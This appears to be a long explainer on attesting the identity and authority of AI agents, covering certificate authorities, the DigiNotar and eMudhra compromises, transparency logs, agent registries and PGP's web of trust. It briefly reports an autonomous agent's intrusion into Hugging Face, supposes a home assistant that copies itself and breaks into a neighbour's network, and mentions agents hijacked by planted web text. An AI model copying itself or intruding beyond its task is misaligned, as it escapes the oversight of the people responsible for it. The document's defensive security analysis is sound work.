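# Decentralized and centralized attestation for AI agents and model outputs

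## What has to be proved about an AI agent's action

In computing, attestation means making a signed statement, which others can check, about another party, a machine or an output. For example, one party might attest that a key belongs to a website, that a processor has loaded a certain program, or that the holder of a document is over eighteen. AI agents are a new subject for attestation. An agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as purchases or code changes. Whoever receives the action (the relying party) has to decide whether to accept it based on what arrived over the network.

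Most of the methods for proving facts about an agent's action predate agents. Certificate authorities sign certificates that bind keys to names, and most of the web depends on them. In a web of trust, which the encryption program PGP made popular in the 1990s, users sign each other's keys instead. Decentralized identifiers are ones that people can create themselves and control with a cryptographic key. Governments issue digital identity documents, and some processors can sign a report of the software they are running. Calling any of these systems centralized or decentralized means little without knowing what the relying party is trying to find out.

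### A ticket for at most $400

A traveller asks an agent to buy her an airline ticket for at most $400. A travel startup runs the agent, the agent relies on a language model that another company hosts, and the airline's booking system receives an order. The traveller is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The startup is the operator. (If she ran the agent on her own laptop she would be both.) Before it sells the seat, the airline might want proof of several claims:

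- that this traveller, and not somebody who has her card number, is the principal;
- that this startup operates the agent, and can stop it if it begins placing a thousand orders a minute;
- that a certain program, and a certain running copy of it, placed the order;
- that a certain model chose the flight;
- that the traveller authorized this purchase at this price.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most of this as "traceable identity", the ability to establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorization. It calls for credentials that have a limited scope and lifetime and that the agent cannot pass on to others.

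The claims about principal and operator matter most after something has gone wrong. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compares it to banks' know-your-customer checks. The link is easy to lose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three ways an organization can know which agent did the damage but not for whom it acted. Several people may share the agent's account, the agent may serve many people while the logs omit whose task was whose, or the identity system may never have linked the agent to an owner. Existing standards can fix these bookkeeping failures.

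When an agent running on one company's model sends harmful requests to another company's service, each company holds only part of the evidence. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Who Owns This Agent?* The service receiving the requests can't see which model company or account is behind them, while the model company has logs for every account but no efficient way to find the right session. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. It became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers leave the same gap. Investigators can close it one case at a time, but the paper's authors worry about the number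 of cases.

### Software, instance and model

It can be hard to say which program placed an order, because one program can run as thousands of copies at once. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports a discussion of this problem at IETF 127, the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The discussion covered client identifiers in OAuth, the standard by which a person gives one program limited access to an account held with another, and how imprecise people have been about whether such an identifier refers to a piece of software or a particular instance of it.

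This difference matters for agents. The startup's agent may be shopping for ten thousand travellers at once, each copy with its own instructions and memory, and an attacker may have hijacked one copy through text planted on a web page. If the airline can identify only the software, it has to block all ten thousand copies or none. Tying identity too closely to one running copy is also a mistake. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that binding an agent to an IP address, a device or a model instance would make its identity depend on temporary circumstances, and proposes separating the logical agent from its current presence on a machine.

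Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make finer distinctions in *AI Identity*. In the airline case, the model is the trained artifact, which is the same wherever it runs. The agent is that model configured with the startup's instructions and a set of tools. The workload is the process running on a server. They also include a delegated identity, which consists of what the traveller has allowed. Proof of one is not proof of the others. They write that a workload credential authenticates "the container and not the content", so the airline learns that the startup's approved process is connected but not what the process will do next. Proving which model ran is a separate problem and requires other methods.

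What counts as one instance is partly a matter of convention. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define it as roughly one chat session, with a user and a history of interaction. Regenerating an answer creates a new instance. Their proposed identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. A fine-tuned version of a system gets a new system part that links to the old one. If the travel agent creates a helper to compare fares, the helper's ID should link back to its parent. They acknowledge gaps in the scheme, since a user can break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or connect two hosted instances into a system of her own that the hosting company cannot see.

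Arbel and colleagues extend the counting problem with a hypothetical case. A home assistant, asked to speed up the internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in another company's model and a group of small open-source agents. Months later the police ask who broke into a neighbour's network, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies count as one agent or eighteen. The article argues that law will need "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into persistent units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches the AI that misbehaved. No certificate can supply that, since many copies with different aims can use the same key. The article proposes a corporation that humans own and AIs run, acting only through a digital certificate. The certificate gives thin identity at once, which is enough for an airline with an unpaid fare. Thick identity is supposed to emerge later,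 as the AIs in charge guard the corporation's money and computing power against others with different goals. The article gives an economic argument for this but reports no trial.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Attestation systems share a small set of cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data in practice gives a different one, and finding two different inputs with the same hash should be infeasible. A hash can therefore stand in for an order, a program or the weights of a model.

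A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the owner computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Most schemes hash *m* as part of this step. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. If someone changes the fare in a signed message from $390 to $930, the check fails.

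A public key is just a long number, and the airline needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement by an issuer that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The airline checks the signature with the issuer's public key. That key may have its own certificate from another issuer, and so on up to a root of trust, which is a key or institution that the airline accepts without more proof.

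Somebody can record a signed order and send it again. The signature will still verify, and the traveller may end up with two tickets. The usual defence is a nonce, a number used only once. The airline sends a fresh random number and the agent includes it in what it signs, so an old recording will contain the wrong number. Keys can also leak. Revocation withdraws a key, certificate or grant before its expiry date, but it doesn't change the signature, so a thief's signature still verifies. The airline therefore has to consult a current list, ask the issuer, or accept only credentials so short-lived that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

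### Identity, authority and intent

If every check succeeds, the airline knows that something with access to the private key signed this order in response to the airline's nonce, and that an issuer the airline accepts has linked the key to a name. It does not know whether the named agent used the key, whether the traveller permitted the purchase, or whether the purchase was a good idea.

Many agents today do not offer even that much. They identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request, much like a password. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, points out that these keys do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and that agents carry them through networks, tools and log files. Giving an agent a person's own login is no better, because the records then show the person doing what the agent did. Otsuka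 and colleagues cite figures according to which only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

Proving an agent's identity also doesn't establish that its action is permitted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether the request is allowed. More than one party can set limits on an agent. If the traveller allows any fare up to $400 but the startup forbids its agent to buy non-refundable tickets, an order for a non-refundable seat at $350 is within her limits but breaks the startup's rule. Flanagan adds that a service can establish that an agent may perform an action without learning who gave the agent that authority.

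Payment companies have begun building systems for this. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's permission as a signed mandate tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead authenticates the agent to the merchant. An airline with only Visa's kind of proof knows which agent it is dealing with, and a mandate would also give it evidence of what the traveller approved.

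Much of this is still unsettled. In a February 2026 NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked industry how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and convey the intent behind it. The proposed project would start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the airline's customer, for later.

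A cryptographic signature can stop the owner of a key from plausibly denying that the key signed, but it doesn't prove that a human understood and intended the particular effect. Surapani and colleagues regard proving this as an open problem, and they argue that more cryptography will not help. For example, when a traveller approves a goal and a probabilistic model turns it into an order, that step leaves no cryptographic record. One of their suggestions is to have a person approve each consequential action. But NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. Their approval is then weak evidence of what they wanted.

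In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) distinguish between whether an agent followed the rules and whether it did what the user wanted. Suppose an agent buys a traveller a $390 ticket with a fourteen-hour layover. The airline can check that the price is within the rules before the sale and confirm it afterwards. Whether the ticket is what the traveller wanted can only be estimated, and they argue that nobody can settle it later either, because the evidence is in her head and her complaints depend on how the trip turned out. For this reason they object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They accept its engineering, which binds amount, merchant and time window, but expect auditors and customers to read the name as a promise that the agent also did what the user wanted. They would have systems report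 a pass or fail on the rules and, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of the match with the user's wishes.

The claim that intent can never be confirmed seems too strong for something as simple as a flight, where the traveller's angry email is decent evidence of what they wanted. But the email arrives after the sale, and the airline has to decide before it. The proposed estimate also has a weakness, which Bhatia and Neuman admit. With no ground truth to test it against, developers will tune it on user feedback, which measures what users tolerate rather than what they intended.

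### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, provide terms that cover much of the later work. Identity binding authenticates a legal identity, such as a person or a corporation, and links it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to license plates, which connect a car to a driver through a registry. The link need not be public. If an agent books a flight, a trusted intermediary could hold the traveller's name and release it only under legal process, or the airline might learn only that a real person is behind the order.

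Certification means making, checking and revoking claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, and whether it deletes sensitive data after use. An agent ID holds at least a unique identifier for one instance, and it can also hold the certificates and the bound identity. For the airline, a useful ID might contain an instance number, a confidential link to the traveller and the startup, and an auditor's certification that the agent asks for approval before spending money.

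In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan expects websites to require agents to carry an ID, with the software that now blocks bots refusing any agent without a valid one. He says enforcement is still an open question, and there are privacy objections, since an identifier that works at many sites can link a person's activity across them.

An ID is useful only if the airline can check it. The earlier paper by Chan and colleagues lists four conditions: the ID arrived as its author wrote it, the stated author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance that presents it, and the airline trusts the author. An attacker can violate the first three by altering the ID in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, which the paper calls instance spoofing. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and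 signatures protect against forgery. Protecting against instance spoofing requires binding the ID to the particular messages that the agent sends, because a copied ID is still genuine.

The paper leaves aside whether the author can be trusted. A signature can verify even if the signed claim is false or outdated. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because less trustworthy sites had more reason to seek certification.

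### Five questions behind "decentralized"

TRUSTe's customers needed a say in whose word counted and a way to withdraw that trust, which better signatures would not have given them. Arguments over centralized and decentralized attestation are mostly about powers like these. There are at least five, and different parties can hold them: creating an identity, vouching for it, choosing the roots of trust, revoking, and keeping the record.

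| System | Who may create an identity? | Who may vouch for it? | Who chooses the roots of trust? | Who can revoke? | Who keeps the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authorities (on the web) | Anyone who controls a domain name | Any authority that browsers accept | Makers of browsers and operating systems | The issuing authority; browser makers can reject an authority altogether | Public transparency logs, which a small number of organizations run |
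| PGP web of trust | Anyone with the software | Any user | Each user | The key's owner; signers can withdraw their own signatures | Key servers and users' own computers |
| Decentralized identifiers with public registries | Anyone, subject to the registry's rules and fees | Any issuer of credentials | Each relying party | The identifier's controller; issuers, for their own credentials | The registry, often a blockchain |
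| Government digital identity | The state, for people and firms on its registers | The state and the providers it approves | The state, by law | The issuing authority | State registers and approved providers |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, usually at manufacture | The chip maker, sometimes with a cloud company | Relying parties, in practice from a few chip makers | The chip maker | The chip maker; relying parties keep their own lists of acceptable software |

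Almost every row combines centralized and decentralized parts. On the web, anyone with a domain can obtain a certificate and many organizations can issue one, but a few software companies decide which issuers to trust. Almost anyone can create a decentralized identifier, but the traveller who creates one still needs a credential to prove anything about herself to the airline. That credential has to come from an issuer the airline already trusts, quite possibly her government.

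A single order can also draw on several rows. The startup might prove its name with a web certificate, the traveller might prove hers with a government credential, and the company that hosts the model might supply a signed report from a chip. The airline would depend on a browser maker's list, a state register and a processor company for one $390 seat. A failure at each would undermine a different claim.

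## Certificate authorities and domain names

The travel startup almost certainly has a web certificate already, because browsers warn people away from sites without one. The certificate authorities (CAs) that issue these certificates cover more of the internet than any other attestation system, and many proposals for identifying agents build on them.

### How a website gets a certificate

Suppose the startup owns the domain travel.example. A program on its server creates a key pair and sends the public key and the domain name to a CA. The CA must then check that the applicant controls the domain. Under ACME, the protocol that automates the process, the CA gives the program a random string to publish, either in a file on the website or in the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into network addresses. If the CA finds the string there, it signs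 the certificate, and no person has to be involved. Older checks relied on postal mail, phone calls and emails. According to Google's *Chrome Security* blog, the industry is phasing out eleven such methods by March 2028.

The certificate follows the X.509 format. CAs keep their root keys offline and rarely use them. The root key signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, and the intermediate CA's key signs the startup's certificate. At the start of a connection, the server sends the browser both certificates. The browser already has the root certificate.

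The browser then verifies three signatures: the root's on the intermediate certificate, the intermediate's on the startup's certificate, and the startup's on data from this connection, which include a nonce from the browser. The third signature shows that the server holds the private key and hasn't just copied someone else's certificate. The browser also compares the name in the certificate with the address it requested, and checks the certificate's validity dates.

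Until March 2026, web certificates could last up to 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers vote on common rules, then cut the maximum to 200 days. According to Encryption Consulting, a security firm, the maximum will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, by which time renewing by hand will hardly be practical. A CA revokes a certificate by adding it to a signed list or by reporting its status when a browser requests it. Browser makers also send users their own lists of revoked certificates.

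### Why one weak authority is enough

None of these checks limits which CA may issue certificates for which name. A browser accepts a certificate for travel.example from any CA whose chain leads to a root on its list, even one the startup has never heard of. The startup can publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for its domain. CAs are supposed to check that record before signing, but browsers don't check it, so an intruder inside a CA or a CA acting on a government's orders can ignore it.

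The risk therefore grows with the number of issuers. If each of n issuers independently has a probability p of being compromised in a given year, the probability that none is compromised is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, using invented figures, 150 independent issuers that each have a 0.1% yearly chance of compromise give 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%.

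The real n is hard to determine. SSLInsights' *Chrome Root Store Policy v1.6* repeats a Google figure from February 2025 that Chrome accepted over 2,300 CA certificates, about half of which issued web certificates. But one company can hold many of them. It is also doubtful that CAs fail independently, since they may run the same software. If failures cluster, years without one are more common than the formula suggests, and bad years are worse. The formula is still useful for seeing what would reduce the risk. The startup gains little by choosing the most careful CA, because an attacker can go to a careless one. Dropping half of the 150 issuers would cut the yearly risk to about 7%.

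### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch CA whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide and which also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the break-in. The intruder entered through the company's web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the intrusion.

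DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every subdomain of google.com. Many browsers that received this certificate checked its validity with DigiNotar's server, which confirmed it as valid for more than three weeks. SANS Internet Storm Center dates these checks from 4 August until 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, a day after its contents had appeared in public. The checks came from 298,140 IP addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues sampled the other addresses and found that most belonged to proxies, VPN servers and exit points of the anonymity network Tor. The number of addresses gives only a rough estimate of the number of victims, since several people can share an address and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not perform the check. The attacker had probably used false DNS answers to send people to counterfeit Google pages, which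 most browsers accepted as genuine. Chrome detected the false certificate because Google had built a list of its own sites' accepted keys into the browser. The attack came to light when a Chrome user in Iran reported the browser's warning.

Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The intruder had compromised all eight CA servers, and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those servers, where Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The signing keys were stored in a hardware module designed to prevent their extraction, but the intruder could use them inside the module once an employee had activated them with a smartcard.

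The CA software may also have been able to produce rogue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. Nobody could tell the two apart, so every certificate DigiNotar had issued had to be withdrawn, including the government's. The company went bankrupt, as De Tomas Colatin notes in *DigiNotar (2011)*.

### What transparency logs detect

Until that user's report, Google had no way of knowing that a Dutch company had issued a certificate in its name. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the breach, makes such certificates visible. A CA submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry. Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari reject certificates that lack these timestamps. An attacker who wants to fool those browsers has to leave a public record, and the startup (or a service it pays)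 can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

The log's operator must not be able to delete an entry undetected, so the log organizes its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains, which the operator signs. To prove that a certificate is among n entries, the log supplies the hashes needed to recompute the path from that entry to the root. This takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes, or thirty for a billion entries. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

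None of this stops a CA from signing a false certificate. The victim has to watch the logs, recognize the false entry and get the certificate revoked, and the attacker can use the certificate in the meantime. The logs also don't protect programs that accept certificates without timestamps.

A case from October 2026 shows how much that last gap can matter. A researcher called Wayne proved that he had the private keys of eight intermediate CAs belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company, by signing a short message with each key. eMudhra had generated the keys eighteen months earlier with almost no randomness, so anyone could work them out from the public certificates and then impersonate any website. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the page that announced the problem, reports that the logs held no entries from these CAs for the period, which indicates that nobody had attacked browsers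 that enforce transparency. The missing entries don't rule out attacks on other software, and the page lists curl, Go, Node.js and Python's standard bundle of roots among the programs that need an update.

An agent that fetches pages through a Python library may accept a forged certificate that its user's browser would refuse, because the library doesn't check whether the certificate was publicly logged. Developers can't easily add this check themselves. Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* tells app developers to stop using third-party libraries for it, because they break when the list of logs changes, and to rely on the check built into Android 16 and later.

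### Who chooses the authorities

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root program to decide which CAs their software accepts. Chrome's policy requires a CA to bring users more value than risk. Google cited this policy on its *Chrome Security* blog to explain why it was removing two CAs, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in 2025.

In the eMudhra case, Chrome and Firefox blocked the weak keys on the day of the report, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Chrome then removed one of eMudhra's two roots and asked how the company had been managing its keys. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the answers did not convincingly show that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. The program announced that Chrome would reject any certificate under the remaining root if its earliest log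 timestamp was after 16 November 2026. eMudhra had already decided to leave the global web certificate business.

Unlike DigiNotar's customers, existing customers kept their working certificates, because the logs let browsers tell old certificates from new ones. A CA can write any date into a certificate, but each log signs its own timestamp, so browsers don't have to rely on the CA's date.

Browser makers also set technical rules for the CAs they accept. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced in December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting CA keys that use a common signature algorithm, ECDSA P-256. Visitors to sites that depend on such a key will see a full-page warning. The hosts of Root Causes, an industry podcast, point out that a requirement from Chrome alone has the same force as one from the CA/Browser Forum, since all the CAs end up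 complying. (The section on governments and dominant companies takes up this power.)

Under Chrome's rules, public web certificates will soon identify only servers, but an agent that places an order is a client. Some companies have also used these certificates to identify client programs, but Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome's Root Program Policy v1.8* explains that new website certificates may no longer allow this from 15 March 2027. The startup's agent will need either a certificate from a private CA, which the airline would have to choose to accept, or some other way to sign its requests.

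### Signed web requests

Websites mostly recognize automated visitors by their IP addresses and by the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a program names itself. Anyone can copy the header, and cloud companies can reassign an IP address from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature on each request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it would work. The startup publishes its agent's public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request, covering at least the site or page it is addressing, and includes the web address of the keys. The airline fetches the keys, verifies the signature, and can store the keys for next time.

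The agent's identity is its web address, so the startup can replace its keys without losing its reputation. The airline and the startup don't need to have dealt with each other before. Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorized the request. An operator with a bad record can move to a new address, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this because its purpose is to make honest agents recognizable.

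The scheme also inherits the weaknesses of web certificates. The airline trusts the published keys because it fetched them over a connection secured by a CA's certificate. An attacker with a rogue certificate for travel.example and a way to divert the airline's traffic could supply different keys. The airline's server probably doesn't use a browser to fetch the keys, so it may not check the transparency logs.

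Web Bot Auth is in use but unfinished. Meunier (2025), of the network company Cloudflare, presented the first drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in May 2025. A working group has since adopted the protocol, and its current draft dates from 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post on the protocol, gives April 2026 as the target for submitting finished specifications, so the work appears to be late. Cloudflare already verifies the signatures for sites that use its services. The same post reports that Cloudflare does not check nonces and recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. Someone who copied a request would then have about a minute to resend it.

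### The Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need more than web certificates. In one example, a company tells its payment agent to send $50,000 to the agent that handles a supplier's invoices, but the agent at the other end has a valid certificate for a look-alike domain that an attacker registered. In another, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model, while its certificate stays valid.

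The proposed registry is built on domain names. To register an agent, a startup applies to a registration authority, which uses ACME to confirm that the startup controls its domain. A public CA issues a certificate for the domain, and a private CA issues one for a particular version of the agent, under a name such as ans://v1.0.0.travel.example. The rules for public CAs forbid names of that kind in web certificates. The registration authority then records the registration in a transparency log. Every change to the agent's software is supposed to result in a new version number, certificate and log entry.

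An airline dealing with the agent can choose how much to check. At the Bronze level, it checks only the ordinary web certificate. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in signed DNS records, which gives some protection against a rogue CA. At Gold, it also confirms that the log contains the registration.

None of these levels would necessarily prevent the $50,000 loss. An attacker who controls a look-alike domain can register it, because the minimum requirements are a domain, a version number, a working address for the agent and a key. All three checks would then pass. A legal entity number, or a certificate from a CA that has verified the organization, would help, but both are optional. The quiet model change could also go undetected. The log proves which version the operator declared, and the monitoring service compares DNS records and published documents with the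 log, but it does not inspect the running code. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is running to future work.

They also acknowledge that the same company may run both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge entries. As a remedy, they propose copying the log's root hash to a distributed ledger that neither operator controls, and letting agents use a registry and a log from different companies.

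The April 2026 draft was set to expire on 15 October. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on the project in November 2026 with the support of eleven organizations and a specification in seven documents. The domain registrar GoDaddy already operates a registry, which it describes in *Discover Verified*. In its June announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026) promised that users could verify an agent's permissions and whether its code was unchanged. The project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, promises less and is closer to the April design. It describes the specifications as drafts and leaves applications to decide what an agent may do.

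### Certificates for short-lived programs

Inside companies, short-lived certificates for software are already routine. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for issuing them to workloads, meaning running programs. When a copy of the startup's agent starts, a local service checks facts about the process, such as which software image it came from and which account it runs under. If these match the startup's rules, the service gives it a certificate with a name like spiffe://travel.example/booking-agent. The certificate may last only an hour, and the service renews it automatically, so nobody has to put a long-lived password into the agent's configuration. (The section on stolen keys considers how much short lifetimes limit a thief.)

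Automation matters here because there are so many identities to manage. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of corporate systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one. Of the standards and guidelines they compared in April 2026, they rated only SPIFFE and the related IETF work on workload identity ready for production. The rating covers authentication, not permission. SPIFFE is also less useful between organizations that don't already trust each other. The startup acts as its own CA, so the airline can't rely on its certificates until it agrees to accept the startup's root.

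Sharif (2026) argues in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* that ordinary X.509 certificates suit agents badly. They last for days or years, while an agent may exist for only milliseconds. They can only be valid or revoked, and lists of revoked certificates may be hours old when an agent is taking thousands of actions a minute. They also have no standard place for spending limits, the model in use, or the chain of people and agents behind a request.

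Sharif would nonetheless keep X.509 and add to it. An APKI certificate would last an hour by default, and the draft recommends a minimum of five minutes, which is still far longer than an agent that runs for milliseconds needs. Extra fields would hold the missing information and a trust score from 0 to 100, which falls when an agent has no recent record of good conduct. An agent that starts at 80 and loses two points an hour would drop to 60 after ten hours.

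A score like that probably wouldn't work for very short-lived agents, which have no time to build up a record. Longer-lived agents could game it. A successful operation earns between half a point and two points, so an agent could climb from 60 to 80, the level for financial transactions, with between ten and forty easy, harmless requests. The spending limits have a more basic problem. The draft recommends marking that field "non-critical", which in X.509 lets software ignore the field if it doesn't understand it. If the airline's system doesn't support APKI, it could accept the certificate without applying the traveller's $400 limit.

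APKI is one person's submission without IETF endorsement, and its stated expiry date was 10 October 2026. The demand it describes seems to exist. Sharif cites a March 2026 industry survey in which 16% of enterprises already issued certificates to AI agents.

### What a domain can answer for

The CA system still has much in its favour, even after DigiNotar. Browsers and operating systems already contain its roots, and a small business can get a certificate without talking to anyone. When something goes wrong, a few companies can act on behalf of almost everyone. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how a single blocklist update protected Chrome users without a browser restart. That response would be hard to match if each relying party kept its own list.

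A CA is also a company that can be located and held responsible. After DigiNotar was hacked, the Dutch state could put its own representative in charge of operations there, and Fox-IT could copy the disks of its servers. But a company can pay damages only from what it owns, and DigiNotar, which went bankrupt, had little to offer the people in Iran whose email an attacker may have read.

The main difficulty for agents is what the certificate identifies. If the airline receives an order with a valid signature from travel.example, it knows which domain to block and roughly where to send a complaint, but not which of the startup's ten thousand running copies placed the order or for which traveller. An ANS name doesn't settle this, because all copies of the same software version share it. SPIFFE can distinguish the copies if the startup gives each one its own name, but the airline would have to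 rely on the startup's records to know what each name meant.

The problem is worse when a platform hosts agents for thousands of unrelated businesses under one domain. A service that judges agents by their domain must then either block all of these businesses or accept them all, including any that misbehave. A traveller who runs an agent on her own laptop may have no domain.

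## The PGP web of trust

A traveller who runs an agent on her own laptop and owns no domain can still offer evidence about the agent's key if people she knows will sign it. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, works this way. Anyone can create a key pair, attach a name and an email address, and ask acquaintances to sign the result. PGP allows certificate authorities but treats them as ordinary users. The free program GnuPG has largely replaced PGP, and both follow the OpenPGP standard.

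### Signers and introducers

Zimmermann's manual, *PGP User's Guide, Volume I* (1994), distinguishes whether a key belongs to the person named on it from whether that person takes enough care when signing other people's keys. The user judges that care by rating each person she knows as unknown, untrusted, marginally trusted or completely trusted as an "introducer", meaning someone whose signatures count. An honest friend with poor judgment should get a low rating. The software needs these ratings to work out whether a key belongs to the person named on it.

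A user who accepts Alice's signatures need not accept Charlie's just because Alice does. The user's trust ratings stay on her own computer, and PGP removes them when she exports a key, because Zimmermann regarded them as private opinions. Because each user picks her own roots of trust, two users can reach opposite conclusions about the same key without either making a mistake.

### Two signatures, then three

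A Linux Foundation tutorial explains GnuPG's classic rule, which accepts a key as valid if the user has signed it herself, or if one fully trusted introducer or three marginally trusted ones have. The introducers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain back to the user's key can have at most five steps. Zimmermann's original program required only two signatures from marginally trusted introducers by default.

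Suppose the traveller's agent sends a guesthouse a signed message to reserve a room. The guesthouse owner has never met the traveller, but two mutual acquaintances, Ana and Ben, have signed the agent's key. The owner has checked Ana's and Ben's keys in person and signed them, and she rates both people as marginal introducers. GnuPG requires signatures from three marginal introducers, so it does not accept the agent's key.

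Then Carla signs it too. If the owner has already validated Carla's key and rated her marginally trusted, the count reaches three and the agent's key becomes valid, two steps from the owner's own key. If the owner has never rated Carla, her signature doesn't count. If the owner had rated Ana fully trusted, Ana's signature alone would have been enough.

The owner now knows that the key belongs to the name on it, but not whether the traveller authorized the booking. If the agent signs a helper agent's key, GnuPG ignores that signature until the owner decides to trust the agent as an introducer of other keys.

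Three introducers are safer than one because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If each introducer wrongly signs a false key 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong together is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, compared with one in 400 for two introducers. But if one person holds all three keys, the probability is 5%, which is 400 times higher, and GnuPG counts three signatures in both cases.

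In *How to find and verify a trust path?*, a GnuPG mailing list thread, Jägenstedt (2013) suggested giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring n signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive n people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a Debian developer, replied that one person can hold n keys, so deceiving that person would be enough. Jägenstedt then proposed listing the trusted keys and investigating any with similar names, which would only catch someone who reused a name. Signatures can also fail to be independent even when the signers are honest, for example if Ana, Ben and Carla all looked at the same forged passport on the same evening.

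Signatures from strangers are less of a danger. An attacker can create a thousand identities and sign a false key with all of them, but GnuPG ignores signers the user has not rated, and users have little reason to rate strangers. In *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) considered a large-scale attack of this kind unlikely for this reason. The defence depends on a person setting the ratings by hand.

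### How far the web reached

Researchers usually measure the web by its "strong set", the largest group of keys in which a chain of signatures leads from every key to every other. *Analysis of PGP keyserver web of trust* (McBurnett, 1996) found 1,291 keys in this set. The shortest chain between two keys averaged 6.4 signatures by one definition, and the longest of these chains had 21.

Ulrich and colleagues repeated the exercise with a snapshot from December 2009. The public keyservers, which store keys so that others can find them, held about 2.7 million keys. Only 325,410 of these were valid and had given or received a signature, and about 45,000 of those belonged to the strong set. *Size of the PGP userbase?* (Pennock, 2013) put the strong set at about 53,000 four years later. These counts leave out unpublished keys and closed groups, such as companies whose staff sign only each other's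 keys. They also count keys rather than people, and one person may own several keys.

Being in the strong set didn't guarantee a usable chain. The average distance between two keys was about six steps, one more than GnuPG allows. Three quarters of the keys could reach no more than about 30,500 of the set's 45,000 keys within five steps. Most keys had only one or two signatures, so the rule about three marginal introducers could rarely help, and many users needed a single path on which they fully trusted everyone. The counts of reachable keys are upper limits, because the researchers could see the signatures but not users' private trust ratings.

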